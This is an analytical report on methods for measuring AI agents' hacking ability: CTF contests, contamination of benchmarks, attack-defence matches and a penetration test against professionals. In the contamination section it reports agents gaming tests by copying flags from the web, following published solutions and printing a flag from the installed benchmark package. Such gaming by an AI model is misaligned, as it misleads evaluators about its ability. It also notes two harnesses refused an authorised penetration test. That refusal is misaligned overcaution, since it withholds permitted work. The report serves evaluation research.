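| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
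|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Cybench's agent | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

The best combination of model and harness scored 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard, and cost about $95 in model use. The same model solved between three and 12 challenges, depending on the harness. The two weaker harnesses were built for CTFs but restricted the model to custom commands or fixed tools, while the stronger ones let it install whatever it needed. Haiku, the weakest model, solved at most three challenges with any harness.

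This is the cleanest comparison between autonomous agents and people on unseen challenges in 2026, but many of the people had the same models through CTFriend. The result therefore compares models that chose their own steps with the same models directed mostly by students. The published solve rates are consistent with a field of 43 teams, and second place in that field is weak evidence of how the agent would do against professionals.

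Tang and colleagues report that the winning agent ran for about four hours, roughly a fifth of the time the human teams had. But in their data, the agent's average times per challenge, including its failures, add up to nearly 15 hours. Four hours is closer to Claude Code's total, so the claim about speed needs correcting or explaining.

Their finding that people were better at reverse engineering is also weaker than it looks. The gap of 10.47 percentage points they report is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. The average gap is about 3.5 points, and two more solves among the 12 agent entries would have reversed it. In cryptography, which they call the agents' best category, 63% of the human teams but only a third of the agent entries solved one of the challenges.

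The proprietary agent's developers then went back to its five failures, with a person giving occasional help. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, above every human team. In one, the agent had worked out that it should run a program with a graphical window, but its machine had no display, and it used its whole budget trying to fix that. A person told it to read the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested that it look at more of the code. The score isn't comparable with the contest results, because the developers knew which challenges to revisit and were no longer competing. But the help was slight, and an evaluator who saw only the final score wouldn't know that a person had helped.

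### Bans, and how organisers enforce them

Some organisers have tried to bring back play without AI. At the 2026 final of LakeCTF, a contest run by the Swiss technical university EPFL, ten teams spent eight hours on about 20 challenges under a complete ban on generative AI. LakeCTF co-founder Luca Di Bartolomeo told EPFL (2026) that most major contests had banned AI only in part, and that the players' enthusiasm for the full ban surprised the organisers. A full ban is easier to enforce among 80 people in one building than among thousands online.

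Checking that teams follow the rules can be hard, as it was at BYUCTF 2026. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* reports that the organisers disqualified 65 teams for cheating before they had a top ten they considered clean. They banned all of the first 21 teams and published the scoreboard days late. They had banned very few teams a year earlier, but admit they may not have been looking. The 65 bans were for cheating of any kind, so it is unclear how many teams broke a rule about AI.

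KalmarCTF relied on teams' honesty instead. Teams could declare that they used little AI and appear on a "humans only" scoreboard that carried no prizes, according to *ritsec 2026* by sylvie, an organiser of another contest. Without prizes, teams have little reason to lie, so this is one of the easier ways to get a usable baseline. However, teams that opt in may differ from those that don't, and they may still use some AI.

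For the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box permitted AI as a "co-pilot" that could summarise code, write scripts or suggest ideas, but said autonomous solving and unattended models were outside the event's scope. It reserved the right to look for suspicious timing and to ask teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in a short interview. An interview can expose a team that doesn't understand its answer, but it is unlikely to catch one that let an agent solve the challenge and then studied the solution. Teams far from the prizes face no interview. An evaluator who used that scoreboard as a baseline would be comparing an agent with people who had openly used AI, in amounts that nobody recorded.

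Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) describes plans for three kinds of event: those that allow AI, those where people compete without it, and those that measure how people and AI work together. The company also wants contests to record wrong flags, computing costs and when a person stepped in. That information would be more useful to an evaluator than a rank. For now, the platform's public figures on agents are mostly solves, times and rankings.

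### Harder challenges and contests between agents

Other organisers changed the puzzles instead of the rules. Players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that the best contests still had enjoyable challenges that resist language models. Puzzles that demand guesswork are an obvious way to hinder agents, but people dislike them. Agents also struggle with the poorly documented internals of large programs, especially when the documentation contradicts the code. LakeCTF had players compete at the arcade game Mortal Kombat and fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string. Tang and colleagues recommend tasks that require several stages of interaction with a program whose state keeps changing, since these stopped many of their agents and remain fair to people if the instructions are clear.

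A contest written to defeat AI gives evaluators a biased measure, because its writers pick tasks on which they expect agents to fail. A low score therefore reflects that selection more than an agent's general ability. Palisade's first contest had the opposite bias, because Palisade chose puzzles that suited agents. Predictions about which tasks will defeat agents also go out of date quickly. Include Security reports that language models gave major help on just two challenges at the DEF CON final in August 2025, but that by December agents working alone could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp CTF, another of the hardest contests.

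Another approach is to let only agents compete. At the AI CTF held during the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026, about 200 teams built agents on AI models that the organisers supplied. According to Seoul Shinmun, the teams designed the agent's structure and prompts, adjusted its behaviour for each type of problem and decided the order in which it should attempt them. The agent then analysed each challenge and chose the method of attack. Because the organisers supplied the models, the AI CTF mostly tested harness design, which is close to the comparison that Palisade could not make cleanly in its events. The South Korean team EQST, which came fifth in the AI CTF, also belonged to an alliance that played in the main DEF CON final, where people and AI competed together.

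A smaller contest was stricter about autonomy. In September 2026, 15 student teams from three universities in Singapore built agents that ran for five and a half hours at Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon*. According to the *hackathon agenda*, teams would be penalised for any human intervention during the run. Rules like this make clear how much human help an agent had, which neither Palisade nor Hack The Box established for all their entrants. But an agents-only contest ranks agents only against one another, so an evaluator who wants to compare them with people still needs people to attempt the same challenges.

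### The players' case for and against AI

Players who object to AI mostly care about the game itself. After the DiceCTF 2026 qualifier, sylvie writes, much of the community agreed that nobody could place well without relying on AI, which spoils the fun for those who play to challenge themselves. One LakeCTF finalist complained that "CTF culture has become predominately about who has better AI". Challenge writers lose out too, since they are far more motivated when they design for a person, according to LakeCTF's Deirdre Rochat.

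OtterSec is more worried about beginners. It argues that scores used to rise steadily with skill, but now even weak players with AI score high, and scores barely rise with skill until the very top. A newcomer who learns without AI therefore sees no progress on the scoreboard for a long time. This is also a problem for evaluators, because they can't use a contest to compare an agent with humans of different skill levels if skill barely affects the score.

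The university study gives this argument mixed support. One player with no experience in any CTF subject kept asking the assistant for explanations, solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among the complete beginners. Others kept asking for the flag and learned little. Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment in introductory programming, in which hints from a language model helped students fix errors but the benefit disappeared when the hints stopped.

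Defenders of AI point out that CTF players have always used whatever tools they could find. Lee's *Capturing the Flag with GPT-4*, an early account of solving challenges with the model, jokes that there is "(almost) no such thing as cheating in CTF". Hack The Box argues that security staff will use AI at work and should practise with it. It gives the example of a UK contest for financial firms in April 2026, won by a machine-learning expert and a senior penetration tester who directed several agents and solved 74 of 76 challenges. Hack The Box co-sponsored the contest and sells training in such skills, so it has an interest in the argument, but employers do want to know what a team can do with its usual tools.

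Players also disagree about whether money now decides the results. Include Security's tester solved nearly everything at BSides San Francisco with a $100-a-month subscription and a one-line prompt, but still finished outside the top ten. The winners ran several models at once on every challenge, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax calls "pay to win" a myth, noting that fewer than 30% of players at the Ph0wn contest have a paid AI account. But cryptax says nearly all teams at the more competitive Insomni'hack seemed to have one, often through an employer or a friend. Both accounts are consistent with the idea that a modest subscription is enough to solve the puzzles, while extra spending buys the speed that separates the top teams.

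## What new challenges and changing targets show that fixed suites miss

Many contest players now use AI, so scoreboards have become a poorer way to compare agents with people. Live tests still offer new tasks, which protect scores from contamination, and changing targets, which test whether an agent can cope with somebody working against it. A test can have one property without the other. A private set of puzzles is new to every model, but the puzzles don't change during the test. In CyberArena, opponents repair the tasks during play, but the tasks are not new.

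### How much contamination inflates scores

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, compared the same agents on old and new challenges. They ran three models in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges dating from 2017 to 2023 and in five online contests from 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt.

| Model and harness | NYU CTF Bench | Five live contests |
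|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All three models' training data extended beyond 2023, so it could have included published solutions to any puzzle in the suite. But the new puzzles may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked the weights that CTFtime gives to contests and found them broadly similar, though a weight applies to a whole contest and is a poor guide to its individual puzzles. They call their evidence suggestive, which is fair, because contamination and harder puzzles would both produce this pattern. The models are also old, so the gap may differ for current ones.

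The agents solved too few live challenges to be ranked. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges, of which each agent solved between nine and 17. Lee and colleagues conclude that the three models kept the same order on both tests. That is true of the averages, but in the D-CIPHER harness GPT-4.1 solved more of the old challenges than Gemini 2.5 Flash and one fewer of the live ones.

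Contamination through web search is easier to prove because it shows up in the agent's logs. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool, its score on the old suite rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves in 540 tries. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the software package that distributes the suite and printed the flag from it. Cheating could therefore account for the whole gain, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges honestly.

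An evaluator can keep an agent from finding published solutions by cutting off web access, but human players routinely look up techniques during a contest, so an agent without search is at a disadvantage. In a live contest, the evaluator can allow search because nobody has published the solutions yet.

It is harder to tell what a model remembers from training. Lee and colleagues tried telling the agent in its prompt not to use prior knowledge of the assignment and to rely on its own reasoning. Across two models, solves fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence, because a model cannot switch off what it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) mixes up the two experiments. It describes the 71 cases as memorisation and the 29% drop as the effect of removing them, but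 the cases came from web searches and the drop from a change of prompt.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer models were giving memorised answers. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four static suites, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. The agents obtained 1,056 flags. Software located the step where each flag first appeared and the step where the agent first made a real attack on the target. Human reviewers examined all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and judged that the models had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from training.

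Nine flags out of 1,056 is less than 1%, which suggests that models rarely reproduce a flag from memory. But this method only detects cases where the model memorised the flag itself. If a model follows a memorised published solution step by step, the software counts the flag as earned. The share of contaminated solves could therefore be much higher than 1%, and the logs aren't enough to determine how much higher.

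Milner and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to memory. The share of flags that followed a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring suite. An agent that lists the readable text in a program file may be analysing the program properly, or it may come across a flag that the author left in view. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated attacks, the models' scores fell by 17% to 23% and their ranking changed. Language models made most of these judgements, though security researchers who rechecked 92 cases agreed with most of them. New challenges would not remove this problem, because their authors can also leave flags in view.

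Contamination can also distort comparisons between developers. Turtayev and colleagues suggested that partial training on InterCode-CTF might explain why OpenAI's models started from a higher score there than Google's. If so, Google DeepMind's low score reflected less exposure to the tasks as well as a weak harness.

### Keeping the answers out of training

Evaluators can get new tasks without waiting for a contest by using flaws that were fixed after a model's training data ended. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, did this with Fider, an open-source program for collecting user feedback. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe how eight models looked for 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers fixed after the models' stated training cutoffs. The agents could read the source code and write test scripts, but they had no internet access. All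 eight models ran in Hacktron's harness, and two also ran in their developers' own coding agents.

GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws in Hacktron's harness and seven in Codex, for published scores of 89% and 49%. The scores give more weight to serious flaws. They fit a scheme in which a critical flaw counts five times as much as a medium one, and missing a single critical flaw lowers the score by 14 percentage points. GLM-5.2, the model that Tenzai used on HackerOne, found seven flaws, one more than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness. With only 15 flaws in the test, a difference of one is too small to rank the models.

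The dates make it unlikely that the models had seen the repairs, but the test still favours some entrants. XBOW and Aikido, which both build AI security tools, originally reported all the flaws in the set. Hacktron had also used Fider earlier to compare its own product with theirs, so its harness may suit this program unusually well. Hacktron sells that harness, which came out ahead. The test also does not measure contamination, because it includes no matching set of older flaws on which the same models might have done better.

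*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair flaws, relies on safeguards rather than dates to limit looked-up or memorised answers. Its agents can contact only the model they run on, so they cannot search for an answer. Its designers also confirmed that every automatic check rejects the repair published by the software's own developers. Reproducing that repair from memory therefore fails, though having memorised it may still help a model locate the flaw.

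Evaluators can also keep the tasks secret. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks 31 model configurations on 100 private web-security puzzles. To solve one, an agent must complete four stages without seeing the source code. On 25 November 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22, so the suite is far from saturated. The low scores don't measure how much contamination inflates scores on public suites, because the four-stage rule is itself demanding. BB Arena also offers puzzles for training AI models, and outsiders have to trust that it keeps those separate from the test puzzles. Every run of a closed model sends the puzzles to that model's provider, so a private set becomes less secret the more often its owner uses it.

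### What a new challenge shares with old ones

A challenge can be new and still need only a well-known technique. Lee and colleagues describe how D-CIPHER solved a 2023 puzzle called "target_practice". The program took a memory address from the player and ran the code there. It also contained a function that printed the flag. The agent listed the program's functions, found this one and supplied its address. The agent could have done this without having seen the puzzle before, because many beginners' puzzles follow the same pattern.

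The flaws in Hacktron's set were also of familiar kinds, including cross-site scripting, a missing limit on guesses at a sign-in code, and an access-control flaw. Milner and colleagues found that agents' attacks looked much alike across all the suites and models, except on web challenges. Once an agent understood the flaw, it typically wrote and ran a script. Most of the variety came earlier, while it was working out what was wrong.

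Knowing standard techniques is a real skill, and the fastest human teams in Palisade's first contest credited it for their speed. A new challenge can test whether an agent recognises a known technique in an unfamiliar program, but it seldom tests whether the agent could invent one, because most authors build their puzzles from the same known techniques.

### Targets that change during the test

Jeopardy-style puzzles have no opponent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model tested on 50 CTF challenges, calls such challenges "at best a proxy" for real operations, partly because real attackers face active defenders. CyberArena's matches include a defender. According to 机器之心, researchers from 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions ran 12 combinations of model and harness through 466 matches.

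The researchers first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 two attempts at each of the 40 tasks without a defender. All three fully solved the same 30. In matches that used those 30 tasks and let the opponent repair the service, the models captured far fewer flags by the third round.

| Model | Solved with no defender | Captured in the third round of a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 30 | 52% |
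| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30 of 30 | 35% |

The three models would have scored the same on a static suite of these tasks. In the matches, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly ahead, and the two-point gap between the other two models is too small to mean much.

Repairs probably explain only part of the drop in the solve rate. During a match an agent must also defend its own service, which leaves less attention for the attack. The researchers also picked these 30 tasks because all three models had solved them. Some of those solves were probably lucky, so the rate would have dropped a little on a second try even without a defender. Matches against an opponent that made no repairs would separate these effects.

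Match records give more direct evidence that defence matters. GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to install its first repair, against 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other models. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, while the others averaged 62%. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service half a minute later. Claude had independently found the same flaw and two variants, but it waited until it could repair all three together and installed the repair after 18.9 minutes. Claude never captured a flag in that match, though a suite that tests only whether a model can find a flaw would have given it full credit.

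CyberArena's scores are relative. A simple way to rank entrants from matches is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength and estimates the chance that A beats B as:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two agents' strengths, so an agent three times as strong as its opponent should win three matches out of four. The researchers' main ranking used a more detailed model, with separate abilities for attacking, defending and keeping the service running. It put GPT-5.6 Sol first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3 with 68.5. A check against Bradley–Terry reversed the top two. In the eight matches between them, Claude Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three, so first place is undecided.

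Relative scores do not saturate, because the opponents improve too. But they cannot measure how good the whole field is, because the formula would give the same chances of winning if every agent's strength doubled. Organisers can partly correct for this by keeping older models in the field. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, which is a usable measure of progress between the two.

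CyberArena's tasks are not new, so its matches cannot rule out contamination. A flag captured after 0.7 minutes could reflect skill or a remembered attack. The contest measures how a changing target affects agents that may already know the flaw.

Other evidence points the same way, but less directly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attack-defence contests between AI agents in 2025 to see whether the agents were better at attacking or defending. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the developers of the CAI agent, reports success rates of about 70% on tests of security knowledge and 20% to 40% in attack-defence contests. Knowledge tests and contests differ in other ways too, so the gap can't show how much of the difficulty came from the moving targets.

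### What live tests lose

Claude solved 15 of 30 challenges in Airbnb's contest, but a live contest can't be rerun to see whether it would do so again. If Claude had had an independent 50% chance of solving each challenge, the standard deviation of its score would have been √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.7, so chance alone could have moved its total by about five in either direction. The real uncertainty was probably smaller, since some challenges were almost certainly within its reach and others far beyond it, but one score isn't enough to tell how much smaller.

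Repeated runs can vary widely. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites an evaluation in which each agent attempted one scenario 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. An agent with a 25% success rate will sometimes win a contest that an agent with an 85% rate loses. The survey's numbers need checking, because it lists five agents, which would make 500 runs, but gives a total of 400.

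Contests also rarely record running time, computing costs or human help, which an evaluator needs to interpret a score. Puzzles and entrants change from year to year, as they did in Hack The Box's company contest. Bug-bounty programmes are even harder to repeat, because the task disappears once the owner fixes the flaw.

Lee and colleagues built software that enters all the agents under test in a contest through one team account. It shows each agent only its own progress and gives each the same budget. It forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers and checks later answers itself, so several agents can try the same new puzzle independently without crowding the scoreboard. The account's public rank combines all the agents' solves, so it means little, but the software's internal records allow a fair comparison.

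The software works with CTFd, a platform used by at least 45 of the 192 online contests between January and August 2025, so an evaluator could pool results from many events. Pooling reduces the effect of luck but does not keep the difficulty constant. Evaluators could address this by entering one unchanged agent in every event, since a fall in its score would suggest harder puzzles.

### Agents and professionals on a real network

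A controlled study can use a real target and still record who took part, for how long and at what cost. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents and ten hired professionals on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, had the university's permission and paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. Agents and professionals worked from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers also built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates specialised helpers and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten in the comparison.

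Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and its severity. A critical flaw earned eight points for severity, a high one five, a medium one three, a low one two and an informational one a single point. The difficulty points depended on whether the tester had exploited the flaw or only confirmed that it existed:

exploited: detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty

confirmed only: detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty

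A hypothetical high-severity flaw has a detection difficulty of four and an exploitation difficulty of five. A tester who exploits it earns 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 points, and one who only confirms it earns 4 − 1 + 5 = 8. Oddly, the harder a flaw is to exploit, the fewer points a tester earns for only confirming it.

| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Place of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
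| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Next professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Cybench's agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| Cybench's agent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The ranking leaves out three harnesses that found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early on.

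The better ARTEMIS entry ranked second on severity alone, third on difficulty alone and third by number of valid findings, so the unusual scoring does not explain its place. However, the best professional had a head start from studying the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine.

The study also shows that a static suite can miss differences between harnesses. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in Cybench's own agent, a difference of one challenge if the percentages are out of 37. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in Cybench's agent. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS does not add security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep working through a long task, which a single puzzle hardly tests. Each entry had only one run on the network, so luck may account for part of the gap.

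The paper's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but that version came seventh, and the one that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the staff who watched every agent throughout its run and could stop it.

The agents and the professionals each missed flaws that the other group found. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that every professional missed because modern browsers would not open its page. The agents' command-line tool could ignore the warning.

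Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so they conclude that it has more trouble spotting flaws than exploiting them. But it had only one try at each hint level, and the results are erratic. It found one flaw with a weak hint but missed it with a stronger one.

The design gave up some realism to gain control. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally block, so the target was real and unfamiliar, but its defenders did not resist. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks, and ten professionals are too few for reliable statistics. The university has repaired the flaws, so nobody can repeat the test on the same network. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies that researchers can reuse.

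### Repeated runs on an unfamiliar network

Repeated runs on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, show how consistently each model succeeds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended one other run.

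A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is p¹², which is 5% when p is about 0.78. The result therefore makes any rate below 78% unlikely. By the same standard, a single success in a contest only makes rates below 5% unlikely.

AISI's median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The network has no planted attack route, and the models had no internet access. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which models had not done in any of its earlier simulations. This is better evidence that models can invent techniques than most new CTF puzzles provide.

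The network did not react as a company would. It ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems first, but a configuration error let them reach the internal ones directly. The error made every run easier, so repeating the test could not correct for it.

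No single design answers every question an evaluator might ask.

| Question | Suitable test | Why it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model better than last year's? | Static suite that models have not saturated | Both models face the same tasks | Contamination may favour the newer model |
| Can the agent solve a puzzle whose answer it cannot have seen? | Jeopardy-style CTF or private tasks | Nobody has published a solution | The technique may still be familiar |
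| Can it succeed while somebody repairs the target? | Attack-defence CTF | Rivals make repairs during play | Scores depend on the rivals |
| Can it find flaws that real owners accept? | Bug-bounty programme | Outside staff judge each report | Outsiders rarely know how many sites the agent tried |
| How does it compare with professionals? | Controlled study with hired testers | Researchers know who took part and record time and cost | Few participants |
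| How reliably can it complete a long attack? | Simulated network with repeated runs | Every run starts from the same state | Defenders may not respond |
| How much does the harness add? | Long, realistic task that runs one model in several harnesses | Only the harness changes | One run of each harness leaves much to luck |
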